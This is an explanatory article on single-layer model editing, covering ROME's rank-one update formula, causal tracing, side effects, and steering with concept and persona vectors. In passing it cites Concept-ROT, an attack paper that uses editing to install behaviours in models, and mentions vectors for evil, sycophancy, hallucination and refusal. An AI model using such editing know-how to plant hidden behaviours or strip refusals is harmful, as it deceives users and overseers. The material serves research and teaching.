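# Why a single-layer model edit fits broad behaviours better than word-for-word recall of long responses

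## What a single-layer edit is and what is claimed about it

Model editing changes what a trained language model does by directly altering a small part of its weights, instead of retraining the whole model. Researchers developed it mainly to correct wrong or outdated facts. A single-layer edit changes the weights of only one layer. Even a very small edit of this kind can alter hundreds of tokens of output, for example by changing the tone of every answer on some subject. But such edits often fail to make a model recite a fifty-token passage exactly.

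### How a model produces a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, but in other languages they tend to be shorter. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a response, the software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so each chosen token changes the probabilities for the tokens after it. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

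Most large language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers, from about a dozen to a hundred or more. Each token occupies one position, which is simply its place in the prompt or the response. At each position the model carries a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the token itself. Every layer then adds two contributions to it, one from an attention block and one from an MLP block. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the rule, leaving out some rescaling steps, as a plain sum:

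stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a vector added at layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 30 unless something in between has cancelled it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another. For each position, it computes a weighted average of vectors from only that position and earlier ones, with larger weights on those that match best. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where the position of "it" draws heavily on "chicken" and "road", the two things the pronoun could refer to. An edit at one position in the prompt can directly influence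 the token immediately after that position. It can reach the rest of the response only through later positions' attention to the edited position, or through the tokens the model has already written.

The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, and also known as the feedforward block) works on each position separately. It has three steps:

1. The up-projection, a weight matrix, turns the stream vector into a longer one. In the original transformer of 2017 the lengths were 512 and 2,048.
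2. A non-linearity acts on each number in the longer vector. A common choice sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so that only some of the entries stay active.
3. The down-projection, another weight matrix, turns the result back into a vector of the original length, and the model adds this vector to the stream.

Many recent models add a gating matrix in the middle of the block, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but the down-projection still comes last. Each layer has its own weights and uses the same ones at every position. A change to one down-projection matrix is therefore present at every token of the prompt and the response, whether or not it has an effect there.

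### How an edit works

Interpretability researchers often describe the MLP block as a kind of memory. The up-projection and the non-linearity detect a pattern in the residual stream, and the down-projection returns the content associated with it. In model editing, the input vector to the down-projection is called the key, and the output vector is called the value. These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention. To change how the model responds to a subject, an editor finds the key that the subject produces and changes the down-projection matrix so that it maps this key to a new value. The edit takes effect when the key is present, and it contributes only the new value.

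*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presented Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, the method that made this approach well known. The paper's running example is an edit that makes the model place the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris. ROME follows a fixed sequence of steps, which most later methods of this family share.

To choose where to edit, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements and recorded its internal vectors. They then ran it again with random noise added to the name of the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. In further runs, they kept the noise but restored the original vector at one position and one layer at a time, to see how much of that probability came back. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at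 the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring MLP output at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The team concluded that the right place to edit was the MLP blocks in the middle layers, acting at the end of the subject's name. To obtain the key, they recorded the vector entering the down-projection at that position and averaged it over a set of texts that ended in the subject's name but began differently.

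The next step is to find the value, a vector that makes "Paris" the likely completion when it replaces the MLP block's output at the chosen position. The editor searches for this vector by numerical optimisation, without changing the weights yet. ROME also penalises vectors that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. Many editors also limit the new vector's norm, or length, relative to that of the original.

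ROME changes the weights only in its last step, when it inserts the new key-value pair with a rank-one edit. This edit adds to the matrix the product of one column vector and one row vector. The matrix then returns the new value for the key, while its other outputs change as little as possible. The edit can shift the output along only one direction. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, and 88.1% of the time when the question was reworded. The unedited model scored about 22% on both.

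In these tests the new answer is short, often a single name, so the optimiser has to find a vector that raises the probability of a few tokens directly after a prompt. The procedure also allows a target of several hundred tokens, but targets that long cause problems.

### Two kinds of long target

Suppose an editor wants a model to answer questions about ancient history in a formal tone. This is a concept-level behaviour, meaning a general way of responding, or a response to a general subject, that can be worded in many ways. An answer about the fall of Carthage might run to 200 tokens, and an enormous number of 200-token answers would count as a success. Using "commenced" instead of "began", for example, would not make the answer worse. The model already has the vocabulary, grammar and historical knowledge.

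An editor might instead want the model to recite one particular 200-token paragraph about Carthage. This is verbatim recall, and only one output is correct. The paragraph may be as formal and as long as the free answer, and a reader might not be able to tell them apart, but writing "commenced" where the paragraph has "began" is now an error. The number of tokens an edit influences is therefore a poor guide to how much the edit has to specify. A formal tone is a single requirement that applies to all 200 tokens, while recall also requires choosing the author's word at every token over all the others that would have fitted.

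### How researchers measure success

Results for the two targets are easy to misread, because the score depends on how the tester runs the model.

One common procedure is teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step and checks only whether the model predicts the next one. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which the tester joins the question to the correct answer and gets a prediction for every token of the answer in a single run. If the model gets the tenth token wrong, it still receives the correct one before predicting the eleventh. Language models are trained the same way, and Jurafsky and Martin define the term in that context. The optimisation of a value vector also typically scores its target text this way.

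In actual use, the model continues from its own output without being given the correct tokens. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared this procedure with teacher forcing on the same edits, with everything else held constant. Every editing method scored lower when the model had to continue from its own output, and the weaker methods lost the most, because one wrong token could now lead to others. The difference is slight for a one-word answer, but an edit meant to produce a 200-token recitation can score high under teacher forcing and still generate text that departs from the target in its second line. A claim that an edit has "stored" a passage therefore means little unless we know which procedure was used to test it.

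A tester who lets the model run freely must also decide how to pick each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same model produces the same text every time it gets the same prompt. Ordinary chat systems mostly avoid greedy decoding because its output tends to be generic and repetitive. They instead draw tokens at random, in proportion to some version of the probabilities. For recitation, greedy decoding is the more lenient test because the right token only has to rank first. In the example above, greedy decoding picks "all" at a probability of only 0.44, while random drawing from the same probabilities would miss it more than half the time.

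Finally, the output can be compared with the target by exact match or by ROUGE-L. Exact match is pass or fail, while ROUGE-L gives partial credit. It scores the output from 0 to 100 based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Suppose the target is "The river floods each spring and the farmers wait" and the output is "The river floods every spring and farmers wait". Seven words match in order, out of nine in the target and eight in the output. The usual formula balances 7/9 and 7/8 to give a score of about 82, even though the output fails as verbatim recall at its fourth word. ROUGE-L can therefore separate a near miss from a complete failure, but a score of 82 is not evidence that the model can recite the sentence. ROUGE-L is of little use for the formal-tone edit, because two good answers to the same question may share few words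 in the same order. Human readers or a separate grading model have to judge those answers.

### The claim and its source

*Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks against language models, explicitly contrasts the two targets. Its experiments showed that editing can install complex behaviours as well as fixed outputs tied to single words. In an appendix, Grimes and colleagues wrote that an edit at one layer and one position, with a limit on the value's norm, is "inherently limited" in what it can make a model do. They did not expect this to be a bottleneck for high-level tasks, and proposed editing more layers or positions where one edit was insufficient.

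The reasoning is plausible, since the edit supplies one vector of bounded length, which cannot determine an output of unlimited length and detail. But the passage combines an observation about what one edit can do with a suggestion about why it falls short. Calling the edit limited and proposing more layers or positions as the cure suggests that the vector cannot hold enough information. If so, recitation should succeed until the text to be recited contains more information than the vector can hold, and any sensible enlargement of the edit should help. But the vector may have ample room and the failure may arise elsewhere, for instance in the optimisation that searches for the vector's value, or in the long path from one edited position to the two-hundredth token of the response. Recitation would then fail well before the vector was full, and a larger edit might not help unless it also changed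 where or how the edit acts.

The second possibility has a precedent in masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that edits to these models worked for one-token targets and got steadily worse as the target grew, which looks very much like a lack of capacity. The cause was a mismatch between the conditions under which the editor optimised the edit and those under which the model generated text. When the researchers included the intermediate stages of generation in the optimisation, the edits recovered much of the lost performance on longer targets. Left-to-right models generate text differently, so the finding does not carry over to them directly, but it does show that a decline with length is not enough to establish a lack of capacity.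 For the models that Grimes and colleagues had in mind, it remains open whether a single-layer edit fails at recitation because it cannot store the text or for some other reason.

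## What one rank-one change to a weight matrix can write

ROME finishes an edit by inserting one new key-value pair into a down-projection matrix. The insertion has an exact formula, which gives the edit's effect on the chosen key and on every other input to the matrix.

### A weight matrix as a memory

A weight matrix W turns an input vector k into an output vector Wk. Meng and colleagues treat this multiplication as a lookup in an associative memory, with k as the key and Wk as the value, an idea Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson proposed in 1972. If the columns of a matrix K are all the stored keys and the columns of V are the matching values, a perfect memory would satisfy WK = V. A real matrix has too few entries to meet that many conditions at once, so Meng and colleagues assume only that WK ≈ V, with W minimising the total squared error. This is a modelling assumption, since language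 models aren't given such a list of pairs during training.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ROME's picture with an older one, in which each hidden neuron of the MLP block has its own key and value, so the memory has a fixed number of entries. In ROME's picture, the key is the whole vector that enters the down-projection, so there are infinitely many possible keys, and the matrix returns a value for each of them. Editing the matrix therefore changes a function of all inputs rather than simply adding an entry to the memory.

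### The formula

The editor wants a new matrix Ŵ that returns the value v* for the key k*, and that otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and its solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- v* − Wk* is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the old matrix returns for k*.
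- C is KKᵀ, a square matrix that records how strongly each pair of key entries tends to be active together.
- C⁻¹k* is the key after a rescaling by the inverse of C. The raised T turns this column vector into a row vector.
- (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is a single number. Dividing by it makes the shift at k* come out exactly as large as the gap.
- Λ is the column vector that results, and it points along the gap.

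The old matrix W is the best least-squares fit, so it satisfies WC = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint changes the condition to ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ, where Λ is unknown. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. Substituting that update into Ŵk* = v* then determines Λ. The stored values V cancel in the subtraction and the stored keys appear only in C, so the editor doesn't need to know which key-value pairs the matrix held before.

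For an arbitrary input x, the formula becomes

Ŵx = Wx + s(x) · (v* − Wk*), where s(x) = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀx / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The number s(x) is the overlap of x with the key. It equals 1 when x is the key itself.

A rank-one edit can change every entry in a weight matrix, but just two vectors determine all the changes. In the smallest GPT-2 model, each down-projection matrix is 768 by 3,072, so a column vector of 768 numbers and a row vector of 3,072 determine the changes to about 2.4 million entries. The rows of the added matrix are all multiples of one another, a pattern that *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

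### Where the numbers come from

Nobody can write down K for a real model, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia articles. They ran the articles through the model, collected 100,000 vectors entering the down-projection, sampled from all tokens rather than just names, and averaged the products kkᵀ. An average works in place of a sum because the overall scale of C cancels in the formula.

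Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions that are common in ordinary text. If the key for "Space Needle" shares a large component with almost every other token, the edit should not respond to that component. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for the rescaling, and adds that the text used to estimate C should resemble the model's inputs in use. In models that generate by filling in blanks, edits carried over to rephrased questions 2.6 percentage points more often when C was estimated from partly blanked text instead of clean text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proves that, among all rank-one changes that return v* for k*, ROME's is the one whose extra output varies least over typical inputs, if those inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution with mean zero and covariance C.

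Averaging the key over several texts, instead of using the bare name alone, raised ROME's overall score from 86.1 to 89.2. In use, then, the model produces a key close to k*, with an overlap near 1, but never exactly k*.

The search for the value minimises a loss, which is the negative log-probability of the target text, averaged over the different opening texts, plus the penalty for changing how the model describes the subject. Gradient descent calculates how the loss changes with each entry of a trial vector, adjusts the vector slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats. Meng and colleagues allow at most 20 steps and stop early if the loss reaches 0.05, which corresponds to a target probability of about 95% if the penalty is negligible. The edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

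The formula stores any vector exactly, even one that fails to produce the target. If 20 optimization steps are too few to fit a long passage, the matrix will return a vector that doesn't produce that passage.

### A two-by-two example

Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged. The edit should make W map the key k* = (1, 0) to v* = (0, 2).

The old matrix returns (1, 0) for this key, so the gap is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2). The denominator is (1, 0)·(1, 0) = 1, so Λ = (−1, 2). The product of the column Λ and the row (1, 0) has rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0). Adding this product to the identity gives a new W with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1).

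| Input | Old output | New output | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the key | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | Λ |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | none |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) | 0.6Λ |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) | −Λ |

The input (0, 1) is at right angles to the key, so the edit does not change its output. The input (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6 with the key, so its output shifts by 0.6Λ. With these particular numbers, the output becomes (0, 2), the value meant for the key, even though the edit did not target this input. If an input points opposite to the key, its output shifts in the direction opposite to Λ.

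The overlaps depend on C. For the key (1, 1) and the input (1, 0), the overlap is one half when C is the identity. If the first coordinate is very active in ordinary text, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, the overlap of (1, 0) falls to about 0.01, while that of (0, 1) rises to about 0.99. The edit then depends almost entirely on the second coordinate, which sets this key apart from ordinary text.

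The edit shifts the matrix's output along the same line for every input, by an amount that depends on the input's overlap with the key. This helps with general behaviours. Prompts about Carthage and Rome presumably produce similar vectors, so if the vector for one is the key, the other gets most of the same shift. But this also makes the edit less precise, because it can only add different amounts of the same vector to the outputs for two similar inputs, even if the editor wants unrelated additions.

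### One trigger position or every position

The phrase "a rank-one edit pushes along one direction" covers two quite different situations, because the same matrix acts at every position.

In a ROME edit, the overlap is close to 1 at the last token of the subject and, if C works as intended, small elsewhere. The new value enters the residual stream at that one position. Positions in these models can't attend to later ones, so the stream at "Needle" is the same when the model produces the first token of its response as when it produces the two-hundredth. Later positions read the value through attention, and Meng and colleagues suggest that attention in the higher layers does most of this copying.

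One fixed vector can still have varied effects. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings "include the stunning Loch Lomond". The edit's target did not include the lake; the model combined the new location with geography it had already learned. Each later position can also give the edited position more or less weight, and different attention heads (the parallel units within an attention block) can pick out different parts of the vector, although they all read the same stored vector.

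Later layers may also process an inserted value differently from knowledge learned in training. Benz and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the sentence "Elon Musk was born in" and decoded the residual stream at each layer to see which tokens ranked highest. In the unedited model, the first sign of South Africa in the top ten tokens appeared at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 that substituted Germany, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. This is a single case, but it fits how the value was found, since it was optimised to raise the target's probability, not to reproduce the model's usual route to an answer.

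LoRA adapters are low-rank additions to a weight matrix that a developer trains on many examples, without choosing a single key. A rank-one adapter on the down-projection adds the same column vector at every position of the prompt and response, multiplied by a number that depends on the input at that position. Higher-rank adapters can end up doing nearly the same thing. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recorded the vectors that trained adapters added at 40 positions, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. It then compared every pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The absolute value was close to 1 for nearly all pairs, so the vectors lay roughly along a single line and differed mainly in size or sign.

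The size of the push can matter a great deal because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose one neuron in a later layer turns on only when the push exceeds 0.3, and another only when it exceeds 0.7. Pushes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 then produce three different patterns of activity, which could favour three different next tokens. With enough thresholds, a single number per position could in principle select among many outputs. So although the edited matrix can add only one direction, the model's output is not necessarily limited in the same way.

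An editor who wanted to use this would face two restrictions. The later layers' thresholds are fixed before the edit, so the edit can use only distinctions those layers already make. One row vector must also produce the right strength at every position, from inputs the editor can't freely choose. That vector has thousands of adjustable entries, so an adapter that acts at every position may store considerably more bits than "one direction" suggests. A ROME edit, by contrast, uses its row vector only to recognise the subject.

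### Side effects

If inputs that resemble the key share the edit, the damage should fall mainly on facts close to the edited one. Meng and colleagues tested this with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts for insertion into a model. After each edit, they tested prompts about related subjects whose answers should have stayed the same. GPT-2 XL gave a higher probability to the true answer than to the inserted one for 78.1% of these before editing and 75.4% after a ROME edit, compared with 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. On this measure, the overlap with neighbouring subjects is small. Fifteen volunteers who compared texts from edited models rated ROME's as more consistent with the new fact than those from a constrained form of fine-tuning, but tended to find them less fluent.

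A rank-one edit damages other facts about the edited subject much more than facts about other subjects. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on artificial facts, so the researchers knew everything the models had learned. Each fact linked two of 200 entities by one of 50 relations. After the researchers edited a single fact with ROME, the models still recalled facts about other subjects that used the same relation in at least 99% of cases. They recalled other facts about the edited subject in 57% of cases in the best configuration and 17% in the worst.

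The formula explains most of this. The subject comes before the relation, and in these models the vector at the subject's position cannot depend on later tokens. The matrix therefore receives the same key whether the question is about the subject's birthplace or employer, and the edit applies its full push in both cases. In a six-layer model, Takahashi and colleagues measured an average push of 19.2 for facts that shared the edited subject and 3.8 for facts that shared only the relation.

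The gap in push strength was much narrower in one of their 24-layer models, yet only 17% of the facts in the group with an average push of 5.9 survived, compared with more than 99% in the group with an average of 4.7. Averages can hide variation, and the two groups differ in other ways too, but the result is consistent with later layers responding sharply to some pushes and hardly at all to others. Among facts about the edited subject, those that were lost tended to have relations similar to the edited one. Damage was also greater for subjects with many connections, at least in the networks where a few entities had most of the links.

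A single ROME edit can also wreck a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reported such collapses in all three models it tested, mostly when the edited subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that a collapsed model typically repeats one word endlessly, and links these failures to an unusually large update matrix.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, traced the large updates to the denominator of Λ, which averaged 9.60 for normal edits to GPT-2 XL and 0.04 for the harmful ones. The cause was a bug in ROME's code, which used the averaged key in one part of the formula and the key of the bare subject in another. The two keys are usually similar, but the first token of a prompt has nothing before it to attend to, and in GPT-2 XL its internal vectors are very different from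 those of later tokens. When the subject was that first token, the two keys hardly overlapped, and dividing by a number near zero made the update very large. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from about 69 to about 26,000 in the worst case.

Using the averaged key throughout kept perplexity at about 71. The correct denominator, k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, is positive for any nonzero key, so a mismatch between two keys can no longer bring it close to zero. The repaired edits stored the value, but they took effect in only 5% of the formerly harmful cases, because a subject with no text before it still did not produce the matching key. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the prompt, success rose to 100%.

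Benz and colleagues later found the same pattern in new examples. An edit that placed China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first token, multiplied perplexity by 50. Editing "Germany" in the middle of a prompt did not cause similar harm, and neither did editing "Sri Lanka", which is more than one token long, at the start. This kind of collapse is therefore a software fault that has been fixed, whereas the loss of other facts about the subject results from the method itself.

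### Which layer to edit

Meng and colleagues chose their layer by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and restores one internal vector at a time. They also tried ROME at every layer of GPT-2 XL. Edits at layer 18, within the range tracing had picked out, carried over best to rephrased questions. They took the agreement as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and compared each fact's tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there. If tracing locates a fact, an edit should work best where the effect is strongest. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding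 the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that there was little variation to predict, since ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. But the result held for rephrased questions, neighbouring subjects and other editing methods. They also tried four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped most when the edit had to work on the same noisy input that tracing uses, and even there it explained only about 3% more of the variation. They still credited tracing with correctly identifying the last token of the subject as the position to edit. They suggested that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so.

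*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* suggests how an edit can work at a layer that played no part in recalling the original fact. The edit adds a vector to the residual stream, which carries it to a later component that uses it. This can activate a pathway that is normally dormant. The paper shows that ROME edits in a wide range of middle layers are nearly equivalent to this kind of intervention. It also predicts that working rank-one edits exist in most MLP layers between where the model reads the subject and where it uses the information. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model kept the fact.

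Later work has mostly confirmed that tracing is an imprecise guide to which layers to edit. Benz and colleagues traced one fact about the Eiffel Tower to layers 16, 12 and 20 under three wordings. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that the best layers only partly overlapped with the traced ones, and chose layers by testing them directly. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to select a block of layers, and reports that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions. On a model that handles both images and text, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measured a success rate of 95.2% for layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% for the last three layers, though it used an editing method based on trained networks, not ROME.

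Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) give the most thorough comparison in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. They edited each sample at every layer of three models and found that using one fixed layer for all samples usually loses very little. On a standard question-answering set, GPT-2 XL scored 0.9993 with the best fixed layer and 1.0000 with the best layer for each sample. The good layers differed from model to model but much less from dataset to dataset. To find good layers without trying every one, they compared the gradients for the old and new answers at each layer and chose the layer where the two agreed most strongly. This beat tracing in most tests, though by only about 2% on average in the combined score. Tracing did better than picking layers at random, so it contains some information about the model as a whole, if not about individual facts.

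WikiBio, one of their datasets, is more relevant to long targets because its biographical entries are much longer than those in the others. GPT-2 XL scored 0.83 on it with the best fixed layer and 0.89 with the best layer for each sample. Llama 2, a larger model, scored at least 0.99 either way. Choosing the layer for each sample therefore recovered about a third of GPT-2 XL's shortfall, but no single layer recovered the rest.

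## Why a broad behaviour can fit in one direction

In a rank-one edit that changes a single fact, the row vector has to respond to one name and the column vector has to produce one short answer. A broad behaviour seems to need much more. To make a model answer questions about ancient history in a formal tone, the row vector has to respond to any question on the subject, whether about Carthage, Sumer or the Roman census, including questions the editor never thought of. The column vector has to keep the answer formal for hundreds of tokens, whatever the topic.

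### A whole subject as a key

Many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. The activation at a given position is a vector with thousands of entries, and its distance along a concept's direction tracks how strongly the concept is present in the text. These directions rarely coincide with single entries of the vector. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained a transformer whose internal units are designed to be readable one at a time. Features tied to particular tokens sat on single units, but abstract concepts spread across many, especially in deeper layers. A rank-one edit can still detect a concept spread this way, because its row vector has a weight for every entry of the input and can add up thousands of weak signals.

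The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to average. Suppose an editor records the vector entering the down-projection for each of n questions about ancient history. Each vector is roughly a sum of three parts: a part m that nearly all text shares, a part c that questions about ancient history share, and a remainder that reflects the particular question and its wording. Averaging leaves m and c as they were. The remainders point in unrelated directions, so they mostly cancel, and their average is only about 1/√n times as long as a single one. The average over n questions on other subjects is m plus another small remainder, so subtracting it removes m:

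average over on-topic inputs − average over off-topic inputs ≈ c + a small remainder

Suppose c has length 1 and each remainder has length 5. The difference between one history question and one non-history question then has a cosine similarity of only 0.14 with c, so it mostly reflects the two particular questions. With 100 questions on each side, the similarity rises to 0.82, and with 1,000 it reaches 0.98.

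This method, the difference of means, is standard in interpretability research. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) applies it to 50 pairs of responses, averaging over the tokens of each response first so that long answers don't count for more. The paper warns that the resulting direction may also encode differences in content or style. Averaging removes only what varies independently of the concept. If the history questions were all longer than the others, length would be part of c.

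An input's score for the concept is its dot product with the direction. In a rank-one edit, this score is the overlap s(x). It is linear in the input, so it varies continuously. Suppose the average question about ancient history scores 1, a question about medieval monasteries 0.6, one about early jazz 0.2, and a bread recipe 0. The edited matrix adds the column vector at full strength for the first, at 60% for the second, at 20% for the third, and not at all for the recipe. A linear layer cannot turn these amounts into something closer to on and off, though later layers may do so.

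Errors cluster where the scores of on-topic and off-topic inputs overlap. A question about parking at a Roman fort may score lower than one about funding for modern archaeology. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the overlap depends only on the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. A cut-off halfway between the averages puts 16% of each group on the wrong side at a distance of 2, and about 2% at a distance of 4. Lengthening the column vector strengthens the push on borderline on-topic questions, but also on borderline off-topic ones.

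The separation is better for some concepts than for others. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that the average difference between paired positive and negative examples separated the two groups better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. A single name can also cover two distinct concepts. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), datasets of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, fell into two distant clusters. Linear classifiers worked very well within each cluster but poorly across them. If two clusters had directions at right angles, the average of those directions would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each.

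Taking the key from a single phrase causes a different problem: the edit can fail when that phrase is reworded. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) used ROME to edit moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, for example by changing the completion of "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates" from "accountability" to "self-incrimination". It tested 300 specific actions under each of four ethical theories. The edits almost always worked on the original wording. They scored 0.79 when only the verb changed, for example from "demonstrates" to "showcases", but 0.27 when the description of the action changed. LoRA adapters scored 0.93 and 0.86 on the same two tests.

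Ripa and Davies suggest that models may store moral reasoning in a more distributed form than facts. But they also point to a simpler cause of ROME's drop: a reworded action no longer contains the phrase that supplied the key. They did not try averaging the key over many descriptions of the action, which might have worked better. Each edit changed the judgement of only one action, so the experiment does not show whether a single edit could change a model's moral outlook.

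### Selecting a behaviour the model already has

The model already learned to write formally from its training text, so the edit's column vector only has to make it do so more often.

To guarantee an acceptable response, an edit must supply −log₂ p bits of information, where p is the total probability that the unedited model gives to all acceptable responses. Suppose the unedited model would answer a question about Carthage formally one time in sixteen. Making it always answer formally takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, whether the answer is 20 tokens long or 200. If only one specific 200-token answer is acceptable, and the model gives each of its tokens a probability of one half, the edit must supply 200 bits. Each additional wording that counts as a success raises p and so reduces the number of bits needed.

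The selection of formal wording is also much the same for every question, so one vector can work for all of them. At each token, the vector makes the more formal options more likely relative to the others, while the rest of the model determines what the sentence is about. The model then continues from its own formal text, which makes further formality more likely even without the vector.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) makes the same argument about personality traits. Training on one narrow task can change a model's medical advice, its political opinions and its choice of dinner guests. The training examples included none of these, so the ability to produce such answers must already have been in the weights. Beckmann and Butlin call the directions responsible "gateway features" because each gives access to a large repertoire the model has already learned. They add that steering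 works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has essentially no effect in late ones, as one would expect if the direction has to be set before the model's way of answering is fixed.

The traits come from a line of research that Anthropic began in 2025 with its work on persona vectors. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the Anthropic team prompted a model to show a trait, prompted it again to suppress the trait, and compared the activations. The team found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and in further tests for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding such a vector to the residual stream while the model writes, called steering, strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The vectors also predicted how a model's character would shift during later fine-tuning. Other researchers have also linked a model's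 refusal of requests to a single direction.

If the traits are already in the model to be selected, their directions should exist before anyone trains it to behave in a particular way. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested this for four traits, including humour, on OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published intermediate versions from its training. For each trait, they combined 20 situations with five ways of asking for the trait to get 100 responses, then did the same with prompts that asked for the opposite. A second model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and they kept only the responses that passed on both. They averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each response, then took the difference between the means of the two sets to get the trait's vector. To test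 the vector, they scaled it to a fixed fraction of the stream's usual length and added it to the stream while the model answered 20 neutral prompts.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They may exist even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent responses. Vectors from these early versions still steered the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final form. Evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens of text, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. A vector can do little to bring out a trait the model cannot yet produce, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute humour's later development to the greater linguistic skill it requires.

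Two experiments with numerical functions separate selection from storage more clearly. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* describes training Gemma 3 12B on inputs and outputs of simple functions such as 3x + 2, each labelled only with a random code name. A single vector, added only at the tokens of the code name, was enough for the model to describe the function in words and in code. The model could already interpret "multiply by three and add two" and only needed to connect it to the name.

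*Beyond Owls* (2026) used a function with no such shortcut: the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. The researchers trained one vector of 2,048 numbers on 48,000 examples, after trying every layer to find the best one. The vector explained about 39% of the variation in new examples of the same kind but failed on altered inputs, where a fine-tuned model kept some of its accuracy. One vector therefore captured part of an arbitrary function, but far less than it could capture of a function the model had already learned.

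### How varied examples cancel the wording

An editor can also find the column vector by optimisation, with many questions and a formal answer to each. The optimiser follows the gradient of the average loss, which is the average of the gradients for the separate examples. Each of those is roughly a sum of two parts:

average gradient = a + (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)/n

Here a is the push towards formality that all the examples share, and each b is the push towards the exact words of one answer. One answer may contain "commenced" and another "the harbour at Utica", so the b's point in different directions. As examples are added, the average of the b's shrinks, as the remainders did for the key, while a keeps its full size.

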